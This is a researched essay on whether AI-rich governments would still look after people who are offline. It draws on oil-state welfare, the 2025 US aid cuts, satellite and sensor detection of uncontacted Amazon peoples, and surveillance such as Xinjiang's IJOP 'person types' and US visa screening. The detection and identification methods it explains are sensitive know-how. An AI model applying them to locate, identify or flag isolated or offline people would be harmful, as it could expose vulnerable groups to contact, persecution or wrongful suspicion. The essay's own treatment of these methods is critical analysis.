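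The figures below for deaths under age five from 1995 onwards come from UNICEF's *Oman* and *Equatorial Guinea*. The earlier figures are UN estimates reposted in IndexMundi's *Oman* and *Equatorial Guinea*.

| Deaths under five per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 216 | no estimate |
| 1982 | 91 | 200 |
| 1995 | 24 | 170 |
| 2014 | 11 | 95 |
| 2024 | 10 | 68 |

The gap is still enormous, but the timing makes it harder to interpret. Over the years when the two countries had similar resource income, deaths fell by 54 per cent in Oman and 44 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, which is not very different. Oman made most of its progress before 1995. Equatorial Guinea's wealth took off only in the mid-1990s, according to the human rights group CESR (the Center for Economic and Social Rights), so the country was poor for most of the period from 1971 to 2010.

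A fairer comparison starts when large sums became available to each country. In the 19 years after 1971, Oman cut deaths among children under five by 82 per cent. In the 19 years after 1995, Equatorial Guinea cut them by 44 per cent, from a somewhat lower starting point and with better vaccines and drugs on the market. The contrast holds even though part of Oman's lead reflects its region. A World Bank blog post puts the fall across the Middle East and North Africa at 87 per cent between 1970 and 2010.

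Other evidence of neglect in Equatorial Guinea is easier to interpret. When GDP per head was over $26,000, CESR reported that almost two-thirds of the population lived on less than a dollar a day. Neighbouring Cameroon had less than a tenth of the income per head, but its poverty rate was less than a third as high. Equatorial Guinea's government also knows less about its people than Oman's does. It has registered the births of 54 per cent of children under five, compared with 100 per cent in Oman. CESR's older figures showed infant deaths rising between 1990 and 2006, but the current series shows them falling, so estimates for a population with so few records can change a lot.

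### Institutions older than the oil

Norway is the usual example of an oil state that treats its people well without the threat of revolution. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinised the government. Politicians who wasted the money could expect to lose office.

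Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is better evidence than Norway alone, because Norway never depended on oil as heavily as other oil states. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of its state revenue, against 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A government that raises most of its money elsewhere still needs people who work and pay tax. Norway therefore shows that voters can control a large windfall, but not whether they could control one that supplied nearly all of the state's revenue.

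### Would a ruler with AI still fear revolt?

Drago and Laine reply to Eibl and Hertog with roughly the argument that if fear of revolution makes autocrats generous, better means of preventing revolution should make them less so. They argue that a ruler who makes concessions under threat still has the same incentive to neglect people, and could return to repression later. They also expect AI to let states spot nearly every serious plot, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless.

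Oman kept providing welfare long after its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, which is evidence against the idea that rulers soon take welfare back. Deaths of children under five fell from 156 per 1,000 births in 1976 to 24 in 1995, and the state still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog also found that repression increased after every type of threat they studied, in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries. Oil-rich rulers tended to combine welfare with repression, so stronger policing did not by itself make welfare unnecessary.

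But welfare lasts partly because cutting it gives the opposition something to rally around, which matters only while the ruler still fears an opposition. The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* describes how Gulf governments cut subsidies and introduced taxes, which decades of scholarship had held they could not safely do. Hertog has suggested separately that Gulf rulers may be imposing a new bargain, in which they have more freedom to change social policy and use heavier repression to enforce it.

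Every ruler in history has had some reason to fear his own people. Human soldiers can defect, and Eibl and Hertog list that risk among the reasons for buying support instead of relying on force. They also found that threatened oil states became no better at administration in general. Oil money paid for clinics, but the states did not gain the ability to know what everyone was doing. If AI gave a ruler that ability and loyal machines, he would lose the main motive for generosity that their study identifies. Drago and Laine's conclusion therefore follows from the theory, but the evidence from Oman suggests that the decline could take decades.

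This applies mostly to services that already exist. A village with a clinic could keep it for a long time through habit and bureaucratic routine, but a village still waiting for its first clinic is in a worse position because there would be no closure for people to protest.

### Help for people who offer little in return

Foreign aid is a test of whether governments help people they neither need nor fear. Donors get something for their money, such as influence and fewer epidemics. But for two decades the United States paid for drugs that kept many HIV patients in rural Zambia alive, although these patients paid no American taxes, could not vote in American elections and posed no threat to American politicians.

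Foreign aid appears to have prevented a very large number of deaths. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports a study of 93 low- and middle-income countries from 2002 to 2021, which linked higher aid from all donors to 39 per cent fewer deaths among children under five. *More Than 14 Million Will Die Following U.S. Foreign Aid Cuts* (2025) reports another team's estimate that programmes supported by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) prevented 91 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. Estimates like these can credit aid with some progress that had other causes. But even if USAID programmes prevented only a tenth as many deaths, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the powerful only help people they need.

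Much of the help stopped in 2025, when the new US administration froze foreign aid in January and closed USAID in July. *Financing the transition* estimates that US health aid fell by 67 per cent that year, or more than $9 billion, and that health aid from all donors fell by about 21 per cent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was abandoning a "charity-based model" and would favour nations able and willing to help themselves. Other donors did not fill the gap, and DevelopmentAid's *One year on* notes that they cut their own budgets at the same time.

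Estimates of the deaths that followed vary widely. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, used the fall in spending to estimate a possible toll of 500,000 to 1 million. Such estimates multiply the lost dollars by the lives a dollar usually saves, so they can be too high if officials protect the most important services or someone else steps in. Both happened with HIV treatment. Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* examined leaked or draft data from PEPFAR, the main US programme against HIV. In 31 countries, the number of people on treatment with its support fell by a total of 3.7 million during 2025, including 2.9 million in South Africa. By the end of the fiscal year, coverage had recovered almost everywhere, partly because governments in the affected countries had acted. The data contain reporting errors, so some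 of the drop may not be real.

NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) describes a study in Zambia, the first to use recorded deaths. Dean Karlan, USAID's chief economist until he resigned in February 2025, led it. USAID had supported HIV clinics in some provinces, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had supported them in others. The freeze disrupted the CDC's clinics for a week or two and USAID's for several months, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

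In the USAID areas, HIV tests fell by 22 per cent in the first three months and the number of people starting preventive treatment fell by 44 per cent. Tuberculosis cases later rose by 21 per cent. Deaths began to climb 10 to 15 months after the freeze. By April 2026, deaths among people receiving HIV treatment had risen by 26 per cent, an increase of 625, and the researchers think the true toll was higher.

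The two sets of provinces may have differed in other ways. The Pulitzer Center reports that Southern Province, which works with the CDC, had taken almost full control of its HIV care by 2024, that other CDC provinces were close behind, and that results had been improving. If care was already improving faster in those provinces, the comparison would make the freeze look somewhat deadlier than it was. Still, deaths rose after a delay, as one would expect when people stop taking HIV drugs, and this makes Rubio's statement that nobody had died because of the cuts very hard to believe.

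The lost $9 billion was about 0.03 per cent of what the United States produces in a year. Its low cost did not protect it, and the people who depended on it had no vote in the matter. A very rich AI economy might likewise fail to keep everyone alive, even if doing so took only a little generosity. *US Presidential Party switches are mirrored in global maternal mortality* links deaths of mothers in other countries to changes of party in the White House, so people abroad were exposed to American political decisions before 2025.

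The United States is restoring some of the money on different terms. The State Department told NPR that it planned $1.52 billion in health assistance for Zambia under a deal signed in October 2026. A draft from earlier in the year tied HIV funding to wider American access to Zambia's minerals, according to Davis Vanguard's *Zambia’s HIV Services Collapse as US Cuts PEPFAR Funding* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. Zambia has copper to trade for aid, but many of the places where offline people live have nothing to trade.

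Charity can therefore save many people whom the donor does not need, but it is unreliable. The 2025 aid cuts did less harm than they could have, largely because patients' own governments still had reasons to keep them alive. If AI weakened those reasons too, governments would do less to make up for the next cut.

### Where oil is a poor guide to AI

Even the most neglectful oil ruler needs crews to run the wells, soldiers who will obey him and foreigners who will buy the oil, and any of them can refuse. Iranian oil workers went on strike in 1978 and helped bring down the Shah. Sanctions crippled Iraq's economy after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace the workers and soldiers, and AI companies to trade largely with one another, so a ruler rich from AI may need people even less than an oil ruler does. But being needed does not guarantee good treatment.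 Gulf monarchies depend heavily on migrant workers and give them far less than they give citizens.

Other differences make the analogy too gloomy. Many oil states, such as Equatorial Guinea, were poor and had weak institutions when the money arrived. The United States, where much of the AI industry is, looks more like Norway because it already has elections, courts and a broad tax base. AI profits also go to private companies first, so a government has to collect its share through taxes.

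But Norway's institutions made sure that oil money reached Norwegians, and most offline people will not be citizens of the countries that tax AI. They are more like the Zambian patients than like Omanis in 1970, who could at least frighten the ruler who held the money.

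## Can AI systems see people who are not online?

How a government with AI treats people outside digital society depends partly on what it can find out about them. Satellites still photograph the roofs and gardens of people without phones or internet access, but the images don't show who lives there.

Seeing people involves four tasks, and a system can be good at one and useless at another. *Detection* means finding out whether anyone is there. *Counting* means estimating how many people there are. *Identification* means telling individuals apart, and usually naming them. *Interpretation* means working out what people are doing, such as whether smoke comes from a garden plot or a logging camp. AI has helped a good deal with detection, but much less with identifying people who have no records. Some of the obstacles to identification are physical, so better software won't remove them.

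### What the instruments can pick up

Instruments differ enormously in detail and price. The figures below are approximate.

| Instrument | Smallest detail | How often it looks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat satellites | 30 m | every 8 days | free |
| Sentinel-2 satellites | 10 m | every 5 days | free |
| Planet Labs' small satellites | 3 m | daily | subscription |
| Sharpest commercial satellites | 30 to 50 cm | on request | $10 to $30 per km² |
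| Small drone | a few cm | when a crew is within a few km | a few thousand dollars, plus the crew |
| Ground station with camera and microphone | faces and voices | continuously | up to tens of thousands of dollars |

A one-hectare garden fills about 11 Landsat pixels, but a 20-metre longhouse is smaller than one. In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, the same longhouse is 40 pixels long. Cloud can hide parts of the Amazon for weeks, so the gap between usable images is often longer than the table suggests. Even so, images now arrive much more often. *Project Guacamaya uses daily satellite images, Amazon-specific AI models* describes an Amazon monitoring project that used to receive Planet images monthly and now gets them daily.

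The Amazon covers about 6 million square kilometres, so one set of sharp images of all of it would cost roughly $120 million at $20 per square kilometre. Having software screen the free images for clearings, then buying sharp images of the promising ones, is far cheaper. At that price, an image of a square two kilometres across costs $80, though sellers often require a larger minimum order.

Drones record much finer detail, but somebody has to bring them close. In 2018 the Brazilian agency FUNAI released drone footage of isolated people walking near a clearing in the Javari Valley. Like aeroplanes, drones can disturb the people below. Smithsonian Magazine notes that photographs from planes sometimes show people, pots and machetes, but that the flights are expensive and very disruptive to residents.

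Ground sensors can record a face or a voice, but only at close range. Agência Brasil (2025) reports that the Providence Project, which studies Amazon wildlife, runs more than 40 sound and image sensors around the clock. *Big Brother-style surveillance gives new insight into Amazon's hidden wildlife* (The Express Tribune, 2019) describes an earlier plan for 1,000 stations, at an estimated cost of $30 million. Spread evenly over the whole Amazon, those stations would be nearly 80 kilometres apart, and a hunting party could easily go years without passing one.

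Some people are hard to detect with any of these instruments. Walker and colleagues call the Mashco Piro of Peru "nearly impossible to track" by satellite, because they are nomadic hunter-gatherers and the software detects gardens. FUNAI's specialists therefore still work on foot. *Arqueologia do presente* (Lobato 2026) describes how they combine traditional and scientific knowledge to read clues in the forest and follow isolated peoples' lives without meeting them.

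### Teaching a computer to find villages

*Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages* (Walker and Hamilton, 2019) was an early attempt to automate the search. It used data on 500 contacted Indigenous villages in Brazil and 25 uncontacted ones in Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. The 11 measurements for each village included the largest area cleared in a single year, the elevation, and the distance to the nearest town and to the nearest lights visible at night. Uncontacted villages tended to have smaller clearings and to be higher up and farther from towns and lights.

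They then trained a *random forest*, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of questions about the measurements, built from a random part of the data, and the trees vote on the answer. Uncontacted villages were so rare in the data that a majority vote worked less well than a lower threshold, so Walker and Hamilton labeled a village uncontacted if about 200 or more of the 1,000 trees voted that way.

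The researchers tested the model on each village in turn, after training it on all the others. It recognised all 25 uncontacted villages, a *sensitivity* of 100 per cent. It correctly classified 98 per cent of the contacted villages, its *specificity*, and mislabelled about ten as uncontacted.

These scores probably overstate the model's accuracy. A model that misses one village in ten would still get all 25 right about 7 per cent of the time. The uncontacted villages were in five clusters, so when the researchers held one village back for testing, the model had often been trained on its neighbours. They also chose the 200-vote threshold using the same tests whose results they reported.

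A more serious limitation is that the model had only learned to tell one kind of village from another, and landslides and storms also leave clearings in a forest. When Walker and Hamilton searched within 100 kilometres of the known clusters, they first had to discard every clearing smaller than half a hectare, because most of those were natural. That left 20 candidates, and they could get sharp images of eight. Five were natural clearings and two were villages abandoned years before. The last, in Colombia, had a single longhouse and freshly cleared land, and was the only one that appeared to be inhabited.

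Walker's team has since moved to deep learning models that detect villages directly in the images. This should reduce the confusion with landslides, since a longhouse has a distinctive shape that a list of 11 measurements can't capture. But an interview published by the University of Missouri System gives no accuracy figures for the new models, and in it Walker said students would still have to separate true hits from false ones.

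Detection can help isolated people get legal protection. The satellite company Vantor (2025), describing its own product, reports that its images helped confirm Yuri-Passé settlements in Colombia without overflights. The government, neighbouring Indigenous communities and a conservation group then used this evidence to mark out more than 3 million acres of protected territory. According to Vantor, this was the first time Colombia had officially recognised an isolated people's land.

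### Why an accurate model raises so many false alarms

Even a very accurate model can produce mostly false detections when it is looking for something rare. If 100 of 10,000 forest clearings are uncontacted villages, a model with 98 per cent sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag about 98 villages and wrongly flag about 198 other clearings.

- The model finds 98 of the 100 villages and misses 2.
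- It wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 clearings, which is 198 false alarms.
- It therefore raises 296 alerts, and 98 of them, or 33 per cent, are right.

If only 10 of the 10,000 clearings were villages, fewer than one alert in 20 would be correct. Greater sensitivity would barely help in the first example, since a model that missed no villages would add 2 correct alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate in that example from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise the share of correct alerts from 33 to 83 per cent.

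How much the false alarms matter depends on how people respond to the alerts. Buying a sharp image for all 296 alerts would cost about $24,000, and someone could look through the pictures in a day or two. Walker and Hamilton therefore expected to lower their voting threshold further, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer villages. Sending a helicopter to each alert would be far more expensive and would frighten the people in 98 villages.

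The two missed villages matter more if officials treat the absence of an alert as proof that land is empty. A mining ministry could require a very high share of votes before the model raised an alert. The resulting map would have few false alarms but would miss more villages, and a company could cite it as evidence that nobody lived in the area it wanted to mine.

### From gardens to head counts

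Outsiders count isolated people by counting the things they build, clear or burn. In late 2014 the Moxihatetea, an isolated group of Yanomami in northern Brazil, abandoned their village. Gold miners had invaded much of the nearby area, and FUNAI and the Yanomami's own association feared a disaster. For a year and a half nobody outside knew where the group was, until satellite fire alerts showed where they were clearing new gardens with fire. Walker and Hamilton ordered a high-resolution image, which showed that the ring-shaped communal house had 17 sections, one more than before.

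House sections are a reasonable guide to the number of families, but cleared land is less reliable. Walker and colleagues (2023) found that one large group's clearings were growing by 17 per cent a year, much faster than its population plausibly could, and suggest that steel tools explain part of the difference. They estimate that the group has 500 to 1,000 people.

Governments count most offline farmers in a census, so the problem is usually working out where in a district they live. Planners often use gridded population maps, which divide the land into squares up to about a kilometre across and estimate how many people live in each. Mapmakers spread census totals over the squares, often using satellite images of buildings and night-time lights.

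Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) tested five of these maps in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*. They compared the number of people each map placed in areas that became reservoirs with the counts recorded for 307 dam projects in 35 countries. Authorities usually make these counts before a dam floods a valley, so that they can resettle and compensate the residents. All five maps showed far fewer people than the dam records, from 53 per cent fewer in WorldPop, the most accurate, to 84 per cent fewer in GHS-POP, the least accurate.

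This led to headlines about billions of uncounted people. In reply, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, applied the study's error rates to the world's 3.24 billion rural residents in 2010 and found that between 1 and 2.6 billion people would be missing. Their lower figure should be about 1.5 billion, because a map that misses 32 per cent of people shows 68 out of every 100, and 3.24 billion people on the map would imply about 1.5 billion more who weren't on it. The world's censuses are very unlikely to have overlooked that many.

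Koebe and colleagues offer several other explanations for the gap:

- The study used maps from about ten years before each dam was finished, but some residents leave much earlier. One German project took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought the settlements soon after it began.
- The sample is heavily Chinese, with 203 of the 307 sites. Without China, one map's shortfall drops from 67 to 12 per cent while WorldPop's rises from 53 to 71, so the ranking of the maps depends on one country.
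- Older maps often missed small settlements and assigned their residents to the nearest larger one, which moves people without removing them from the total.

Researchers behind four of the five maps also replied jointly. According to WorldPop's summary, they argued that the maps count these people but put them in the wrong place. The models treat lake boundaries as fixed, so a map may treat a valley that is now under water as if it had always been a lake, and put its former villagers on the shore. When the researchers extended the comparison five kilometres beyond the reservoirs, the differences between the maps largely disappeared.

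That supports the idea that people were misplaced, but it doesn't rule out an undercount. The maps rely on much the same censuses, so they could match even if census takers had skipped a village.

Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study* includes a clarification that the researchers added in November 2026. They had not estimated the world total, they wrote, and people missing from the right place on a map may still have been counted. This concedes the critics' main point, but the local errors remain, at least in maps up to 2010, the last year the study could test. The shortfall in WorldPop's map fell from about 80 per cent in 2000 to 32 per cent in 2010.

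A five-kilometre error hardly affects how much vaccine a district orders for its farmers, but it could matter a great deal if an AI system used the map to decide whom to warn about a flood or whether anyone lived on a proposed mine site. Koebe and colleagues report that small settlements were still hard to detect in the forests of the Colombian Amazon, so a zero on the map is especially weak evidence that land there is empty.

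### Putting a name to a face

Satellites can't identify anyone by their face. From directly above, an adult covers one or two pixels in the sharpest commercial images. Facial recognition works best with at least 50 pixels across a face, which requires pixels about 3 millimetres wide, a hundred times finer than those in the satellite images. To record that much detail from 500 kilometres up, a satellite would need a mirror more than 100 metres across, even without atmospheric blurring. AI can sharpen an image by guessing the missing detail, but the result would be a plausible face, not necessarily the right one.

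Cameras on the ground can capture a clear picture of a face. Facial recognition software compares that face with stored ones and can name the person if the matching face has a name attached. Otherwise, it can only establish that the same unknown person passed two cameras. In 2024, Survival International published photographs of dozens of Mashco Piro people on a riverbank in Peru. Software could perhaps recognise some of them in later pictures, but no outside database holds their names.

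Offline people are easier to identify if they have relatives who are online. A farmer who has never used a smartphone may appear in her nephew's photographs, with her name in the caption. If he sends her money through a shopkeeper's account, the payment note may name her as the recipient. She becomes easier to identify each time another relative gets a phone, even if she does nothing differently.

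Data from other people's phones can also mislead. A market trader whose SIM card is registered in her cousin's name leaves a detailed trail of calls and locations, but a system that relied on the registration would attribute them all to the cousin. It could track the trader's location throughout the day without identifying her as a separate person.

### What people are doing

Satellite images are easiest to interpret when an activity leaves a large and distinctive mark. *Amazon Mining Watch* (Boyda, 2026) describes a new set of neural networks that scan Sentinel-2 images for gold mining, with results up to the middle of 2026. For each patch of forest, the software estimates the probability that mining is under way. Mining pits are hard to hide, so this method can work even if the miners have left no digital records.

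A small village leaves much fainter signs, and they can stop without explanation. Walker and colleagues followed a settlement on the Peruvian side of the border with Brazil that cleared a little over a hectare a year from 2006 to 2015 and about 3 hectares a year in 2016 and 2017. For the next five years, satellites detected no clearings or fires that could show where the villagers were. They may have moved, joined another group, given up gardening or died. Even a better model couldn't determine which from the images, because they don't contain the evidence.

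Ground sensors can observe people directly. *Enclosure and Camouflage Design of a Prototype Remote Monitoring System* (Barajas, Torres and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that monitors a river in Colombia's Amacayacu National Park for boats carrying illegal miners and other intruders. A radar mounted eight metres up a tree detects boats within 175 metres and points a zoom camera at them. The system then emails photographs to park rangers through Starlink. The designers painted the device in camouflage so that people wouldn't find and damage it. It had run for eight months when they wrote the paper, but they had not tested whether it caught or deterred anyone. The radar responds to any moving boat, so rangers must judge from the photographs whether the people on board are miners or local residents going fishing.

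### Do wildlife networks record people too?

Most new sensor networks in the Amazon are designed to monitor animals. One of the most ambitious is Amazon.ia, which would combine satellite images with camera traps, sound recorders and *eDNA*, the genetic material that living things shed into water and soil. Its draft plan, *Actionable Biodiversity Intelligence for the Amazon* (May 2026), proposes 10 to 30 permanent core sites and many more temporary ones, some of them in Indigenous territories. AI models would analyse the data as it arrived and send alerts to park managers.

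The project is still at an early stage, with trials at two sites in Brazil and Peru. The May draft included a request for $50 million over five years. Geekweek Interia's *Oplotą Amazonię siecią czujników, dronów i AI. Miliony na rozwój projektu* (2026) reports that the project now has $14 million from the Bezos Earth Fund, Jeff Bezos's environmental charity, will also use drones, and would need about $100 million to realise its full potential. Lake (2026), in *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030*, reports that the charity has a new round of more than $100 million in grants for protecting the Amazon, partly for monitoring with AI and satellites.

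A network like this will almost certainly record people. Camera traps typically respond to anything warm that moves, microphones pick up voices and gunshots, and eDNA samples can contain human DNA. Some wildlife software is designed to detect people so that biologists can set those images aside. A widely used model from Microsoft, one of Amazon.ia's partners, sorts camera-trap pictures into animals, people and vehicles.

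Amazon.ia is also meant to draw conclusions about people from data on animals. In an example from the draft, a park manager receives an alert that mammal diversity in one zone has fallen by 35 per cent in a month, investigates, and discovers an illegal hunting camp. But isolated people hunt too, and such a fall doesn't show who did the hunting. A ranger who followed an alert like this could accidentally make first contact with them.

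This could happen at or near some of the planned sites. Tiputini, one of the first core sites, is beside Ecuador's Yasuní National Park, where the isolated Tagaeri and Taromenane live. Another is on the Los Amigos river in Peru, and Mashco Piro live around its headwaters.

The draft discusses ownership of the wildlife data in detail and calls for Amazonian institutions to control it, but it doesn't cover what happens to recordings of people. Mamirauá Institute's related *Mamirauá Declaration on Biodiversity Monitoring in Amazonia* (2025) came out of a joint meeting with the AmazonIA initiative, according to DFKI's *Transforming Biodiversity Monitoring in the Amazon*. Its signatories go further, promising safeguards for human rights and the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples for any activity that affects their land.

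The declaration doesn't mention isolated peoples, who can't give informed consent without the contact they refuse. Taken literally, the declaration would keep sensors off their land. Contacted communities can decide for themselves, and some run their own equipment. Última Hora's *Ecuador tiene su primer observatorio indígena de biodiversidad en tiempo real* (2026) reports that Sharamentsa, an Indigenous community of about 100 people in Ecuador, operates a biodiversity observatory in its part of the forest.

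Accidental recordings would be fairly easy to limit. According to the Amazon.ia draft, camera traps can now identify species on the device, before sending anything to a server. Similar software could delete pictures of people immediately. However, park managers who also want to catch poachers have a reason to keep those pictures, and a camera cannot reliably distinguish a poacher from someone who lives in the park.

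## Why would a government watch people who leave few digital records?

Governments sometimes watch people who leave few digital records. Where almost everyone leaves records, having none is unusual, and a security service may treat it as suspicious. Watching these people is expensive because someone has to go and look for them, and most of them are doing nothing that a government would want to stop.

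Suppose 10 of a city's million adults are planning an attack, and 5 of those 10 have given up their phones so that police can't trace them. If 30 per cent of adults have no phone, the 5 plotters are among 300,000 people. A person without a phone then has a 1 in 60,000 chance of being a plotter, not much higher than the 1 in 100,000 for the city as a whole. If only 1 per cent have no phone, the chance is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the city's average. The chance is higher only because more of the other adults have phones. Not having a phone is still very weak evidence against any one person, since 9,995 of the 10,000 people without phones are innocent.

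An offline farmer in a low-income country is fairly inconspicuous because most people there are offline too. She would stand out more if her neighbours went online and she didn't, even if she stayed offline only because of the price of a data plan.

### The Xinjiang police app

The best-documented system that treats missing data as suspicious is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police used in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Beginning in late 2016, the Chinese government detained up to a million of them in "political education" camps. The IJOP combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, petrol stations and electricity meters, and flags people for officials to investigate.

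Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is a study of the mobile app through which officials communicated with the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers. They recreated some screens and read the source code behind others, and a person who knew the app recognised the results.

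This method provides good evidence of what the app prompted officials to look for in November 2017, when the version studied came out. It can't show how often each alert occurred or how the central system selected people to flag.

The code contained a list of 36 "person types" that deserved special attention. Some involved religion, such as unofficial imams and people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. Many others involved data that was missing or didn't match:

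- people who had used a smartphone and then stopped, or who now used only a basic phone
- people who had gone "off-grid" since the start of 2016 and had not accounted for the gap when officials visited their home
- people who kept away from their neighbours and seldom used their front door
- households with a missing electricity meter number, or with more or fewer people at home than they had reported
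- people whose phone, car or ID card did not match their registered identity.

"Off-grid" meant that the platform had lost track of a phone, an ID card or a vehicle. It then sent an officer to find out why and record the reason from a menu. The reasons for an ID card included hospital, school, work elsewhere, criminal detention and political education, so the authorities could apparently trigger an alert by detaining the card's owner.

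People could be flagged for giving up a smartphone only if an earlier record showed they had one, so a herder who had never owned one would not have been flagged. But officials also collected data by hand, and Xinjiang made up for missing records mostly with labour, using little AI. From 2014, it sent 200,000 officials to make regular home visits, and local governments told them to gather information from "everyone in every household". An Associated Press investigation, Kang's *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (2025), reports that the police also recruited nearly 100,000 officers and set up more than 7,000 outposts. Much of the software seems to have consisted of simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate".

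In Xinjiang, the authorities would have treated the market trader whose phone is in her cousin's name as a case to investigate. One former resident told Human Rights Watch that her mother had bought a SIM card with her son's ID and used it to call her abroad. The authorities detained both mother and son.

According to leaked documents that Kang describes, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017, and officials detained most of them. A software bug wrongly put hundreds of people in the high-risk category, and a former police officer who checked ID cards found that the cameras often misidentified people. Officers were nevertheless told that "computers cannot lie". People lost points in the risk scoring for being Uyghur, which is hard to reconcile with the Xinjiang government's claim that it does not target any ethnicity. The government also says that it uses the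 technology against terrorism and crime and respects privacy.

More recent evidence suggests that the surveillance has continued, though less is known about its rules. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the platform as still in use. Drawing on government documents from 2024 and 2025, C4ADS reports that Xinjiang has digitised its medical, school and court systems and that signs of ethnic identity can trigger an alert. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that Chinese authorities use large language models to automate censorship and improve surveillance. Chinese companies are also developing such models for minority languages, according to CNN. CNN also notes that Beijing has said ASPI has "no credibility" and objects to its US government funding. None of these accounts establishes whether officers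 still visit people who give up their smartphones.

Refusing to take part could still lead to detention in 2023, according to Zhang Yabo, who was a police officer in Xinjiang until that year. In the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* (2026), he describes a campaign that began in early 2023, in which the authorities detained people for up to 15 days if they had not joined state labour programmes. The foundation is an anti-communist campaign group, but his account fits the 2017 list, which included people who were unwilling to "enjoy" government policies or join official activities.

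### Visa applicants with no online presence

The United States has applied a milder version of the same reasoning to foreigners who want to visit. In a cable to all embassies, *Enhanced vetting for All Nonimmigrant Visa Applicants Traveling to Harvard University* (May 2025), the US State Department told consular officers to consider whether "the lack of any online presence" might reflect evasiveness and cast doubt on an applicant's credibility. It told them to consider the same about private accounts, and described the checks on Harvard-bound applicants as a pilot for wider screening.

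The wider screening came less than three weeks later, with somewhat softer wording. The US State Department's *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025), known from a transcription that circulated among immigration lawyers, covers all students and exchange visitors. It tells officers to consider whether private or restricted accounts reflect evasiveness. For applicants who seem to have no online presence, it says only that local embassy staff can provide context when an officer assesses the applicant's credibility.

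The department has since extended the online review to more visa applicants. It added skilled workers on H-1B visas in December 2025 and many other groups in March 2026, including diplomats' domestic workers, religious workers and victims of trafficking. Foreign journalists, along with professionals from Canada and Mexico, followed on 1 October. The latest public notice, the US State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026), instructs the newly added applicants to make all their social media profiles public but does not explain what happens to someone who has none.

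The June cable replaced guidance from March 2025 but did not mention the Harvard cable, so the harsher wording may still apply to people going to Harvard. The June wording is the most recent known for other students. The public notices do not specify which wording applies to people added since then, and the law firm Seyfarth warns H-1B applicants that having no online presence can sometimes count against them.

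Asking local staff for context is a sensible safeguard. Almost all Harvard applicants have an online presence, but a diplomat's housekeeper may come from a village where few people do. An officer who knows the village can recognise that her lack of accounts is normal, whereas software that compared her with the average visa applicant would flag her. The Identity Project, a civil liberties group, objects to the whole approach in *US State Dept. says silence or anonymity on social media is suspicious* (2025). It argues that neither the US Constitution nor human rights treaties allow a government to treat online silence as suspicious, and that dissidents may stay anonymous because their own governments would punish what they write.

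The June cable assigns the searching to the officer who interviews the applicant, and warns that embassies might have to schedule fewer interviews. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Dept. of State announces expanded screening for H-1B, F, M, and J* relays a law firm's account that US consulates in India then cancelled H-1B appointments en masse from mid-December 2025 and rescheduled some for 2027. If AI did the searching, the department could extend the review to every visitor without hiring more officers.

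### Hill peoples who avoided the state

Governments were trying to make people legible long before computers. The political scientist James C. Scott, who popularised the term, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that early modern rulers knew little about their subjects. Villagers knew who farmed which field, but they recorded it in local measures and names that an outsider couldn't use. States imposed permanent surnames, standard units and land maps so that an official in the capital could work out who owed what. They mainly wanted taxes, soldiers and early warning of rebellion, though the same records later helped them vaccinate people and pay pensions.

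Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) describes people who stayed out of government records in the highlands that run from Vietnam to north-eastern India, an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres. He argued that many of them descended from people who had fled slavery, conscription and taxes in the valley kingdoms, and that they organised their lives to stay out of reach. Rice in a flooded valley field ripens all at once, so a tax collector knows when to come. Cassava can stay in the ground for up to two years, and anyone who wants to confiscate it has to dig it up. Hill farmers also moved their fields, lived in small, scattered groups and changed their ethnic identity when it suited them.

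The historian Victor Lieberman replied that people in the highlands of Borneo lived in similar ways, although they had no powerful lowland state to flee. Some of what Scott took for evasion may just be how people farm steep hills. A scattered village with shifting gardens looks the same in a satellite image whether or not its founders were fugitives, which makes it hard to infer their motives.

Scott thought that roads, aircraft and telephones had already ended most of this kind of evasion by the middle of the twentieth century. AI removes some of what was left. A family that clears a new garden can no longer count on distance to hide it, because software can detect the clearing in satellite images, although it can't measure how much cassava is under the soil. Moving away used to be the best defence, but in Xinjiang people who had moved out of their registered area were one of the 36 person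 types.

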